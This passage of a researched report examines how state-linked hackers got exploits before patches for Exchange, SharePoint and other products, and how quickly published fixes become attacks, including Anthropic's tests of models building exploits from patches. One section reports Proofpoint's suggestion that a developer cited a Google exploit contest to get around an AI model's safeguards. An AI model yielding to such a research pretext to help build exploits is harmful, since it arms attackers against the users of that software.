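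FOXTROT is weak evidence of whether the group planned its response or improvised it. The tool was not specific to Barracuda's gateways and resembled publicly available code, so the group may already have had it. The choice of victims is stronger evidence of planning. Within about two weeks of the patch, the group was putting its most persistent tools on a small set of valuable targets in several countries, which would have been difficult without already knowing which of its hundreds of victims mattered. It probably worked out its priorities, and perhaps part of DEPTHCHARGE, before the campaign was discovered, and improvised the rest.

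Around 30 November 2023, UNC4841 began exploiting a second zero-day in the gateways to install new versions of SEASPY and SALTWATER on a "limited number" of devices, according to Computer Weekly's *China’s UNC4841 pivots to new Barracuda ESG zero-day*. On 21 December, Barracuda again updated the gateways itself, and it disclosed the flaw three days later. It is not known whether the group already had this second exploit in May. If it did, losing the first one would have mattered less to it than the intensity of its response suggests.

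## How do several state groups come to attack just before a patch?

In the Ivanti and Barracuda attacks, investigators saw one main group at work before disclosure. But in 2021 several Chinese groups began attacking Microsoft's Exchange mail servers within days of one another, and the same happened with Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025. Nobody has publicly established how all these groups got a working exploit. Some of the Exchange attackers probably had test code written by the researcher who reported the flaws, but who leaked it is unknown. For SharePoint, several experts suspect a leak from Microsoft's programme for warning security companies early, mainly because of the timing.

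### Exchange in 2021

On 10 December 2020 Orange Tsai, a researcher at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE, found a flaw that let an outsider get past the login on a Microsoft Exchange server. Researchers call this flaw ProxyLogon. DEVCORE combined it with another flaw into a working test exploit by 31 December and reported its findings to Microsoft on 5 January 2021, according to TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions*.

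Somebody else was already using the flaw, and Volexity traced attacks on its customers back to 3 January. The intruders chose their targets carefully and mainly wanted particular people's email. Microsoft attributed the early attacks to Hafnium, the Chinese group it now calls Silk Typhoon. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reports that Microsoft received warnings of attacks from the Danish firm Dubex on 27 January and from Volexity on 2 February. On 18 February Microsoft told DEVCORE that it planned to publish patches on 9 March.

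The targeted attacks turned into worldwide scanning on 26 and 27 February, and attackers began planting backdoors quickly. ESET, a Slovak security firm, saw another group, Tick, break into an IT company in East Asia on 28 February. LuckyMouse and Calypso broke into government mail servers on 1 March. The Winnti Group hacked two companies on 2 March, a few hours before the patches came out. ESET also saw break-ins from 1 March that it could not match to any known group.

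The attacks came just before the patches partly because they led Microsoft to release the patches a week early. If the groups knew of a release date, it was probably the original one, 9 March, so they may have expected more than a week with the exploit.

Some groups attacked before the patch was released on 2 March, so ESET ruled out that they had built their exploits by studying it, as UNC5221 probably did with one of Ivanti's patches in 2025. Either someone had given them details of the flaws or they had found the flaws themselves. Another set of attacks started only hours after the release and hit around 650 servers between 3 and 5 March. ESET could not tell whether those attackers already had the exploit or had quickly built one from the patch.

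ESET identified more than ten groups that had probably used the flaws, nearly all of them interested in espionage. It could not rule out that some had taken over web shells planted by others instead of using the exploit themselves. It found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, counting only servers visible to its own products. KrebsOnSecurity reported at least 30,000 hacked organisations in the United States alone. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, explained that such totals combine what large internet and hosting providers see on their own networks, so they are not exact.

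It is also unclear whether Hafnium widened its own attacks. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the original attacker changed strategy in late February and began attacking tens of thousands of servers. But Matthew Meltzer of Volexity told TechTarget that the mass attacks "could very well be the work of different threat actors". Neither had evidence as direct as the matching web shells in the Ivanti case.

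### SharePoint in 2025

In mid-May 2025 the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $100,000, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). The contest's rules required him to give the details privately to Microsoft, so other hackers learned that someone could break into SharePoint but not how the attack worked.

The patches of 8 July fixed two flaws in servers that organisations run themselves, not in Microsoft's cloud version. One flaw let an attacker pose as a legitimate user, and the other let an attacker run commands. Microsoft (2025) linked attempted attacks from 7 July to Linen Typhoon, Violet Typhoon and Storm-2603. Researchers call the campaign ToolShell.

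Microsoft's findings support the claim that the three groups were attempting break-ins by the day before the patch, but not The Wire China's (2025) description of "a massive global campaign" that day. Most of the known damage seems to have come later. Storm-2603 began deploying ransomware on 18 July, and on 25 July Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) described widespread attacks "over the past several days". The victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and The Record reports that the Dutch firm Eye Security counted at least 400 governments and businesses among them.

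The attackers would not have needed a leak to bypass the 8 July patches, because anyone could study those patches once they were public. The attempts on 7 July, a day before the patches, are harder to explain without a leak.

Installing Microsoft's second set of fixes was not enough to keep out intruders who had already stolen a server's machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these secret keys to check whether certain data is genuine, and the attackers' web shell copied them. Anyone holding the keys could pass off their own data as genuine and install programs on the server, including backdoors, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*. The fixes repaired the faulty code but left the keys unchanged, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys after updating and then restart the server's web software.

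At least one group, APT27, probably had both the Exchange and the SharePoint exploits before the patches were released. Microsoft calls the group Linen Typhoon, and ESET calls it LuckyMouse. Having both exploits early is consistent with a regular source, although such an active group might also have obtained them in different ways.

### A leak from Microsoft's partner programme

Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of vulnerabilities before Microsoft releases patches. It began in 2008 and had around 100 members by 2025. Most members received the details 24 hours before a patch, but a smaller group could get them up to two weeks before, The Wire China reports. Some notices included proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack so that companies can test their products against it. A leak of such a notice would give hackers a working exploit and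 a deadline for using it. If several groups received it, they might well start attacking within days of one another.

Some technical evidence suggests a leak in the Exchange case. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that a few of the attackers' web shells used the password "Orange". Orange Tsai confirmed that DEVCORE's test exploit had used the same password. An attacker who had found the flaws independently would be very unlikely to choose that password, so at least some of the attackers had probably seen DEVCORE's code or something derived from it.

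The Wall Street Journal reported a second similarity, between attack tools used from 28 February and proof-of-concept code that Microsoft had sent to some MAPP partners a few days earlier (summarised in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange*). That timing fits the programme's rules, since 23 February was two weeks before the planned patch release on 9 March. About ten of the roughly 80 members at the time were based in China, but Microsoft would not say whether any of them had received the code.

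The code could also have leaked from DEVCORE or Microsoft. DEVCORE searched its employees' computers and internal systems between 3 and 5 March and found no sign of a break-in. Microsoft said it had seen no indication of an internal leak. Each company was investigating itself, and a three-day search could miss a careful intruder. A leak from a partner is the most likely of the three, given the Journal's report, but the published evidence does not identify the source.

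The case for a SharePoint leak depends more on dates. Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first known attempts came on the day of the last notice, and a group that had seen the June notice would have had almost two weeks to prepare. Childs called a MAPP leak "the likeliest scenario". He also noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, but this is weak evidence because Chinese groups could have produced that traffic however they got the exploit. No investigator has reported a clue like the "Orange" password in the SharePoint attacks.

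Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from MAPP in May 2012 for breaching its confidentiality agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). After the Exchange attacks, Microsoft also suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking, and TechCentral's *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (2021) reported that Microsoft was considering changing what it shared and when. Microsoft did not publicly name the companies or confirm that they had leaked anything.

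Microsoft also employed engineers in China. After ProPublica reported on them, the company stopped using them to support the US Defense Department's cloud systems. An employee could in principle pass on details of a flaw, but there is no public evidence that any of these engineers did so.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's foreign intelligence service, can see the flaws reported under the country's two-day rule, according to research by Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne. Scenarelli told The Record that no other country requires people to report zero-days to the state before telling the vendor.

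The rule cannot explain the Exchange attacks, which happened months before it took effect in September 2021. It also would not have given the Chinese government the SharePoint flaws directly, since a Vietnamese researcher found them and reported them to Microsoft. The flaws could have entered the Chinese system through a MAPP member, so the rule is relevant mainly because it might lead a Chinese member to pass on what Microsoft had told it.

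The rule may not have required this. Mosk describes a duty on vendors to report flaws in their own products, which would not cover a security company that had only been warned about a flaw in SharePoint. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) describes a wider duty on any company or researcher that identifies a flaw.

Companies also pass flaws to the MSS under separate arrangements. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP and found that 12 were official "technical support units" for a flaw database run by the MSS. Ten of the 12 were in the top tier, which requires at least 20 submissions a year, including at least three flaws the database classes as critical. A company with such a quota has a reason to hand over any flaw it learns about, but this doesn't prove that any of these companies submitted a flaw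 it learned about through MAPP.

The evidence that Chinese authorities pass flaws on to hackers is indirect. In 2017 Recorded Future studied 300 flaws and concluded that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) probably assessed serious ones for use in its operations before publishing them. The Chinese database delayed its entry for one Microsoft Office flaw by 57 days while a Chinese group was exploiting it. The US database had already listed that flaw, so the case is better evidence that the MSS delayed a warning at home than that anyone shared a secret. Recorded Future had also picked flaws with unusual delays or links to Chinese malware, so its sample is weak evidence of how often this happened.

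Later evidence supports this. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days after the reporting rule took effect, although the rise could have had other causes. In chat logs leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, executives discuss whether they could get details of a flaw from the police ministry. This suggests that contractors saw the state as a possible source of flaws, but the logs do not show that i-Soon got the details of this one.

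### A central supplier or a shared contractor

The Record reports that, after the Exchange attacks, Mandiant told the US Congress that so many groups attacking at once suggested an organised system for distributing exploits, possibly run by a central "quartermaster". Such a supplier would explain how groups with different targets and malware could receive the same exploit at the same time, and why this has happened more than once.

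Chinese groups do share other tools. According to ESET, only the Winnti Group used the ShadowPad backdoor until the end of 2019, but at least five more groups had it by March 2021. One of them, Tick, also had the Exchange exploit before the patch. Tick could have obtained both from the same supplier, although ESET did not find a common source.

The clearest case of a shared exploit came in 2026, when several state-aligned groups adopted the browser attack kit described in Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026). In *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026), a Proofpoint researcher said the groups' code was practically identical, which ruled out separate development. Proofpoint could not determine whether the state, a contractor or some other channel had supplied it. Less is known about the Exchange and SharePoint exploits, because no published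 comparison of the groups' code establishes whether it had a common author.

The SharePoint attackers do not appear to answer to the same authority, which is one difficulty for the theory that a state-run quartermaster supplied them. The Record links the three groups to the Chinese military, the MSS and the ransomware business. The MSS might give exploits to its own hackers, but it is less clear why it would supply the military, and even less clear why it would supply criminals. Microsoft has not found any link between Storm-2603 and other known Chinese groups.

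A private contractor could supply an exploit to several groups without any of them cooperating. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* analyses internal files from the Chinese security company Knownsec and concludes that it works for both the military and the MSS. Martin describes ShadowPad as a possible model, in which a private developer builds a tool and sells it to several state customers. A contractor that also sold to criminals could explain Storm-2603's involvement, which makes a shared contractor somewhat more plausible than a single government supplier, at least for SharePoint. However, no public evidence shows that Knownsec or any other named company supplied either exploit.

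A contractor or quartermaster would still need a source for the exploit. Either could have passed on code that leaked from MAPP, so these explanations are compatible.

### Tip-offs between groups

The group that first used an exploit may have told others about it once the group expected the exploit to stop being useful. Hafnium had several chances to notice that its Exchange attacks were no longer secret. In January, Dubex stopped an attack on one of its customers. On 29 January, the security firm Trend Micro published an article about web shells on Exchange servers, though the firm attributed them to a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Jacob Herbst of Dubex thought the attackers had most likely found out that a fix was coming, but he did not know how.

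Pilling of Sophos pointed out that groups normally avoid sharing tools, because one group's mistakes can expose another's operations. That reason not to share is much weaker shortly before a patch, because the exploit will soon be far less useful.

Scenarelli said it was often unclear whether groups share working code or only warn each other that a flaw exists. With only a warning, each group would still have to find the flaw and build its own exploit. ESET saw four known groups using the Exchange flaws within about three days, which suggests they received working code or detailed instructions. A tip-off from Hafnium would explain the "Orange" password only if Hafnium had itself obtained DEVCORE's code.

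### Independent discovery

Two teams sometimes find the same flaw separately, which is called a bug collision. Orange Tsai announced on Twitter that DEVCORE had reported a serious flaw, without naming the product, and hoped there would be "no bug collision", according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. A collision is a reasonable explanation for Hafnium's attacks in January. The flaws had been in Exchange for more than ten years, and the earliest known attack came before DEVCORE had told Microsoft anything, so a MAPP leak cannot explain that attack.

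The dates are still suspiciously close, since DEVCORE finished its test exploit on 31 December and the first attack Volexity recorded came three days later. Someone who had broken into DEVCORE in December could have stolen the findings before Microsoft received them. A single theft would explain both the January attacks and the later "Orange" password, but DEVCORE found no sign of one.

The groups that began attacking in late February are very unlikely to have discovered the flaws separately. All of them would have had to find the same ten-year-old flaws and build exploits in time to attack within the same few days.

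The SharePoint case is less clear-cut. Any hacking group could learn from the demonstration in Berlin that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and had seven weeks to look for it. Pilling said that Storm-2603 had been exploiting other SharePoint flaws since at least April, so this group already knew the product well. But even if one group found the flaws unaided, it is unlikely that three did and were all trying to use them by 7 July. Julian-Ferdinand Vögele of Recorded Future told The Record that there must be "some other explanation in the background".

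### What Microsoft changed

In July 2025, the month of the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft restricted MAPP for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. It confirmed the change on 20 August, and a spokesman said these countries would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The affected companies would no longer get proof-of-concept code. Windows Central reported that they would instead get "a more general written description" when the patches came out.

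Under the programme's current, slightly more generous rules, Microsoft gives these companies general information six hours before its monthly patches, while other members can get details 24 hours or five days ahead. Its partners still include Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Antiy and DBAPPSecurity. Excluding them would make it harder to protect customers in China, and Adam Kozy of the consultancy SinaCyber argued that their membership also gives the United States a better view of what China can do.

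Six hours is little time to build an exploit from a general description and spread it among several groups. The restriction should therefore keep most leaks by Chinese members from enabling attacks before a patch, if they ever did. It would not stop members elsewhere from leaking, or groups from learning of flaws in other ways. The BlueMoon kit, for example, relied on a browser flaw that Google had already fixed in public source code, so its developers did not need a MAPP leak to find it.

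Microsoft has not publicly said that a MAPP member leaked either exploit. When it imposed the limits, it did not give details of its investigation or name the affected companies, according to SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access*. The Record wrote in late 2025 that nobody had publicly confirmed any transfer from a MAPP partner to the MSS.

China denies carrying out offensive cyber operations. When asked about the SharePoint attacks, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China opposes hacking and rejected "smears and attacks against China", Cyber Security News reports.

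## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an attack?

The BlueMoon attackers were using a working browser exploit 21 days after the fix appeared in public source code and six days before the updated browser reached the public. In tests published in June 2026, an AI model turned other fixes into exploits within hours. Those exploits did only part of what a complete browser attack must do. The October 2026 attacks on the web language PHP show that much work can remain after the first working exploit.

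### How a fix gives away the flaw

A patch changes only part of a program, so anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to see what changed, a technique called patch diffing. For example, if the new version checks the length of some data before storing it, the old version probably accepted data that was too long. The attacker then has to work out how to get such data to that part of the program. The first success is often a crash, which confirms that the attacker has found the right flaw. Turning the crash into control of the machine usually takes more work, because modern software has several defences against this.

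Comparing versions is harder when the source code is secret. Microsoft distributes Windows only as machine instructions, and the tools that convert these back into something like source code cannot recover most of the names and structure that make a program readable. Attackers also have to wait for Microsoft to release the patch, because they cannot see the fixed code before then.

In open-source projects, the patch gap gives attackers a head start. Chrome, Edge, Brave and Vivaldi are built on the open-source project Chromium. A fix goes into Chromium's public code first, then through testing, and finally into an update for each browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, restricts access to its reports of security flaws, but outsiders can still read the code that fixes them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 Firefox fixes and found a median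 wait of 19 days between a fix's publication and its release to users. To use that time, an attacker has to recognise the security fix among many ordinary changes.

### BlueMoon: four groups in a week

On 7 August 2026, Chromium's developers published a fix for a flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. The fix did not reach the general release until 3 September, which left a patch gap of 27 days. Proofpoint saw the first attack on 28 August.

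BlueMoon combined three flaws. The first let a malicious web page run code inside the browser, and the second let that code get past a protective layer around the JavaScript engine. The third, in Windows, let the code escape the browser and install other programs. Chromium's developers had already fixed the first two in public, and Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked from those fixes. All three were still zero-days when the attacks began.

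The first group to use the kit was Violet Typhoon, which had also attacked SharePoint in 2025. A 2024 US indictment linked the group to a front company set up by the Hubei provincial office of China's Ministry of State Security. From 28 August, the group emailed links to a small number of US non-profit organisations, mining companies and commodity traders. Some senders posed as students looking for internships. Anyone who clicked the link saw a loading page for a few seconds while the exploit ran, and then a genuine website. If the exploit worked, the group installed a browser extension that was disguised as a Google AI assistant and stole logins.

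Three more groups followed on 2 and 3 September. One, which Proofpoint considers China-aligned, attacked US aerospace companies on 2 September and installed the ShadowPad backdoor. On the same day, another group attacked a manufacturer in Vietnam from a hacked government email account. Proofpoint believes this group is very likely spying but has not linked it to any country. The fourth group, also suspected of links to China, began on 3 September by attacking governments, consultancies and financial firms in Singapore and Indonesia.

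The number of groups therefore rose most sharply on the day before the release and the day of the release. Proofpoint did not publish daily totals of emails or victims, so it is unclear whether the attacks also peaked then. The count of four groups is a minimum, because Volexity reported further activity with the kit and Proofpoint thinks more groups may have had it.

This campaign was much narrower than the mass attacks on Ivanti devices. A group using BlueMoon had to persuade someone to open a web page, so it could not scan the internet for vulnerable machines and break into them one after another. All four groups chose their targets. The campaign resembled the Exchange and SharePoint attacks in that several groups adopted the same exploit shortly before a patch.

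### Was the kit rushed?

Proofpoint concluded that the attackers had probably rushed to use BlueMoon before the expected patch. Its best evidence is that the browser exploits worked on the latest version of Chrome, but the Windows exploit worked only on older systems, including several versions of Windows 10 and the first release of Windows 11, which ruled out many potential victims. The Windows component also appeared to date from 2025, so the developer had probably added an existing exploit to the new browser exploits. A developer with more time would have had good reason to look for a Windows flaw that worked on current machines. However, the developer may have used the older exploit simply because they had no newer one.

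The final stage of the attack was also crude. By default, the kit downloaded a program to the victim's disk and ran it in a way that security software could easily notice. Developers of browser exploits usually take much more care to avoid detection. But the default may have been a placeholder for each group to replace. The group that attacked the Vietnamese manufacturer and the one active in Singapore and Indonesia both changed the final stage, while Violet Typhoon kept a simple download.

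The attackers set up the web addresses and servers that delivered the exploit on the day of each campaign or in the days just before it. This is consistent with a rush, but attackers often register new addresses for phishing anyway, to avoid lists of known malicious sites. The other groups' adoption of the kit is stronger evidence, because they began using it within six days of the first known attack, when they could expect it to lose much of its value soon.

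None of this shows how long the exploits took to build. If the developer started from the fix of 7 August, the exploit for the first browser flaw took at most three weeks. It could have taken much less, because the developer may have started later or finished well before the first attack.

### Signs that AI helped to build it

Proofpoint found several signs that an AI system had helped to write BlueMoon. The code contained unusually detailed comments about earlier failures, the changes that followed and the limits on later versions. It recorded extensive information about each run and included a message to the tester that read "please send the full log back". One comment referred to a handover document in a format that AI agents commonly use to pass work between sessions.

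The code contained several references to a contest in which Google pays researchers for exploits against its JavaScript engine. Proofpoint suggests that the developer might have been working on an entry, or might have mentioned the contest to get around an AI model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate research.

Proofpoint acknowledges that these signs do not prove AI was involved. Human programmers also keep logs, write detailed comments and hand work to colleagues. Even if an AI system wrote much of the code, the comments cannot show whether it worked out how to exploit the flaw or mainly helped a skilled developer test and tidy the program. The 2025 date on the Windows component also suggests at least part of the kit existed before this project.

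BlueMoon suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI has made exploits faster to build. Proofpoint says that fully working Chrome attacks have historically been rare and valuable, and that a rushed kit shared among several groups may reflect falling costs. But the groups may have been careless for other reasons, above all because the release was only days away.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence of what AI can do with a fix. They gave several of the company's models published patches and tested whether each model could produce a crash and then a working exploit. The most capable was Claude Mythos Preview, whose early users had found many flaws in their own products.

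The first experiment used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the code change, a severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed the developers' own test for the flaw, which could have shown how to trigger it. A crash counted only if it occurred in the old version and not the new one. An exploit also had to work only on the old version, and it had to read a secret file that JavaScript should not have been able to reach.

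Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes each. The model then produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Each flaw got up to three attempts, and these times combine the fastest successful attempt at each stage, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. Opus 4.8, a publicly available Anthropic model, produced crashes for 11 flaws but only two exploits.

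In the second experiment, the models worked without source code. The researchers selected 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. Each could let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The models received the programs from before and after the fixes, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public description of each flaw. They tested their work on a running copy of Windows Server 2025.

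Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows and eight to gain full control. Producing the crashes cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the longest exploit took about 5.7 hours, and SecurityWeek reports that the model produced all eight within 18 hours. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never gained full control.

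| Test | Flaws | Crashes by Mythos Preview | Working exploits by Mythos Preview | Working exploits by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's estimates of which flaws attackers are likely to use. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of them. It gained full control through one that Microsoft had called unlikely. An organisation that used these ratings to decide which patches could wait would have delayed fixing some flaws that an AI model could already exploit.

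A real attacker would have had to do more than the models did. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to break out of the rest of the browser, which BlueMoon did with its Windows flaw. The Windows exploits required existing access to the machine. The researchers also told the models which code changes fixed security flaws, which an attacker watching a public project would have to work out. Xiao and colleagues add that a campaign requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

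Even with those limits, 16 exploits from 39 patches is a large change. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. The comparison is loose because Mandiant studied real attacks, while the AI models built exploits in a laboratory. But the models took only hours to do the part of the work for which attackers had most needed scarce experts. Models released since the tests can probably do it faster.

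### React2Shell and PHP2Shell

Real attacks can also begin soon after disclosure. In December 2025, groups linked to China were exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use to build their pages, within a day of its announcement. That is far quicker than BlueMoon's three weeks, but the React2Shell attackers needed only one flaw and could reach vulnerable servers directly over the internet. We also can't tell from such a short delay whether a group built its own exploit from the fix, copied a published one or already knew about the flaw.

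The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came before any public fix. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. Together, the flaws could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found them in August 2026 with help from an OpenAI project. The researchers and PHP's developers planned to keep the flaws secret until the patches came out on 21 October, but someone leaked information about them on the forum Hacker News on 20 October. Many organisations took their websites offline until they could patch.

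Amazon found an even earlier attempt, on 17 October, in records from its honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. According to an account by Amazon's CJ Moses, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), the attempt came through a commercial service that hides a user's address. Amazon took this as a sign of a malicious attacker rather than a researcher, but did not name a group or a state, and did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. They may have leaked, or the attacker may have found them independently. No fix had been published yet, so the attempt doesn't show how quickly someone can turn one into an attack.

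From about 02:00 GMT on 21 October, 12 hours before the planned release, Amazon saw more attempts, apparently from several attackers. The leak was public by then, so they may have used it. Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, hundreds of thousands within two hours afterwards and eventually millions. But many of them used code that did not work on ordinary servers. Two days after the patches, dozens of experts said they knew of no successful attack (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). One obstacle was a standard defence that loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit written for a test machine may fail elsewhere.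 The security firm VulnCheck found a way past this defence but said it had been "far from trivial".

Successful attacks began soon afterwards, on a much smaller scale. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese campaign that broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (Dream, 2026) counts 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 that matched the exploit. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only planted a web shell. On the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, the attacker also stole logins and explored the internal network.

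Dream, a security firm, believes that this attacker built an exploit specifically for the firewalls instead of copying a public one. The attacker prepared separate settings for 11 versions of the firewall software but fully tested only one. PHP2Shell also gave only limited control, so the attacker had to combine it with a flaw in Linux, the operating system that the firewall software runs on. The AI tests mostly left out this kind of additional work.

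The campaign may have taken longer than two or three days to prepare. Dream dates the start of the operation's setup to 8 October, almost two weeks before the patches. If the attacker was already working on PHP2Shell then, the information came from a leak or independent discovery. But the early setup may have been only general preparation, such as arranging servers.

A state may have been behind the campaign, but the public evidence does not establish it. Dream based its attribution on the attacker's use of Chinese, Chinese AI models and tools popular with Chinese hackers, any of which a criminal or contractor could also use. The interest in a government target fits espionage better than ordinary crime. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel thought the report described a known Chinese attacker that specialises in edge devices. Nobody has publicly linked this attacker to the attempt of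 17 October.

The role of AI is similarly unclear. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and set up an AI hacking platform to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also thought the style of about 40 scripts suggested AI assistance. But it had no direct evidence that these tools had written the scripts or the exploit.

### How much of the delay is left?

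Industry-wide averages alone don't show how quickly attackers can turn a published fix into an attack. The mean time from patch to first exploitation was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. That figure can fall simply because zero-days become more common, even if nobody gets faster at working from fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined records of disclosure and exploitation and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This evidence is broader than a laboratory test, but a faster overall pace can also have several causes. The tests on Firefox and Windows come closest to measuring how long an attacker takes to turn a particular fix into a working exploit.

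For many flaws, an attacker with access to a capable AI model can now understand a fix and write a first exploit in hours rather than weeks, for a few thousand dollars at most. Secret source code offers less protection than it used to, since Mythos Preview produced as many exploits for closed-source Windows as for open-source Firefox. But the model failed to produce exploits for 23 of the 39 patches in the tests.

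The remaining delay comes from making an exploit work on real systems and getting it to the right targets. By 30 October, nine days after the PHP patches, attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress sites, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). Millions of websites use WordPress, which runs on PHP and had looked like one of the most exposed targets. The firewalls were easier in one respect, because every device running the same software version has much the same setup, so an attacker who tunes an exploit for one can try it on all the others.

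The time defenders need to install a patch has not shrunk nearly as much. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. A day after PHP's developers released the patches, Censys counted about 1 million internet-facing PHP services with the fix and more than 41 million on affected versions. The developers released no patches for versions older than 8.2. The firewalls in Dream's report ran one of these older versions, so their owners had to wait for a fix from the firewall's manufacturer.

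## Is a surge after disclosure always a state changing its behaviour?

No, attacks often rise after disclosure regardless of who used the flaw first, because many more people then know about it. By late August 2023, for example, someone was exploiting Citrix Bleed, a flaw in network devices made by the US company Citrix. Citrix released a patch on 10 October, and mass attacks began about two weeks later. Criminal groups caused much of the known damage, and there is no public evidence that the original attackers contributed to the surge.

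### Who was using Citrix Bleed before the patch?

The flaw affected Citrix's NetScaler devices, which direct traffic into an organisation's network and often serve as its VPN. It let an outsider read parts of the device's memory without logging in. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant*, Citrix said it had found the flaw itself and that customers and partners had given it no sign of any attack when it released the patch.

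On 17 October Mandiant reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since late August, against technology companies and governments. The firm had discovered the August intrusion only that week, while working for a client. Charles Carmakal, its chief technology officer, said the attackers' identity was unknown and that the firm was assessing whether they were spying. *CitrixBleed vulnerability goes from bad to disastrous* (Cimpanu, 2023) describes the early attacks as small and includes professional services firms among the targets. These targets are consistent with espionage, but criminals attack the same kinds of organisation.

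By 31 October Mandiant was tracking four groups that exploited the flaw, all of them uncategorized, according to Hackread's *Mandiant Tracks Four Uncategorized Groups Exploiting Citrix Vulnerability*. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, reports that all four explored their victims' networks with several of the same programs, and that two used the same tool to steal passwords. This is weak evidence that the groups are connected, because many of the tools are common in ordinary offices.

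Even closer similarities between attacks would not prove that one group was behind them. IT Security Guru (2026) describes attacks on a later NetScaler flaw, nicknamed CitrixBleed 2, in which the same account names and attacker-controlled computer names recurred across victims. The security firm Huntress concluded that the intruders were following ready-made instructions, which more than one group could use.

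It is not publicly known which of Mandiant's four groups, if any, carried out the August attack. The Record's *‘Citrix Bleed’ vulnerability targeted by nation-state and criminal hackers* reports that Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, confirmed on 21 November that both state hackers and criminals were exploiting the flaw. The article does not name a state or say when the state hackers began, so they may have started exploiting it only after disclosure.

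Citrix Bleed therefore does not show that one state group switched from quiet use to mass attacks. To show that, someone would have to identify the August attackers and link them to break-ins after 10 October, as Volexity did in the Ivanti case with a distinctive web shell. This link is harder to find here because an attacker could exploit the flaw without installing anything on the device.

### How much of the surge came from ransomware groups?

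Several working exploits appeared online between 23 and 25 October, and Cimpanu writes that mass exploitation was well under way within a day. By 1 November, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen attacks or probes against NetScaler devices from 158 internet addresses over ten days.

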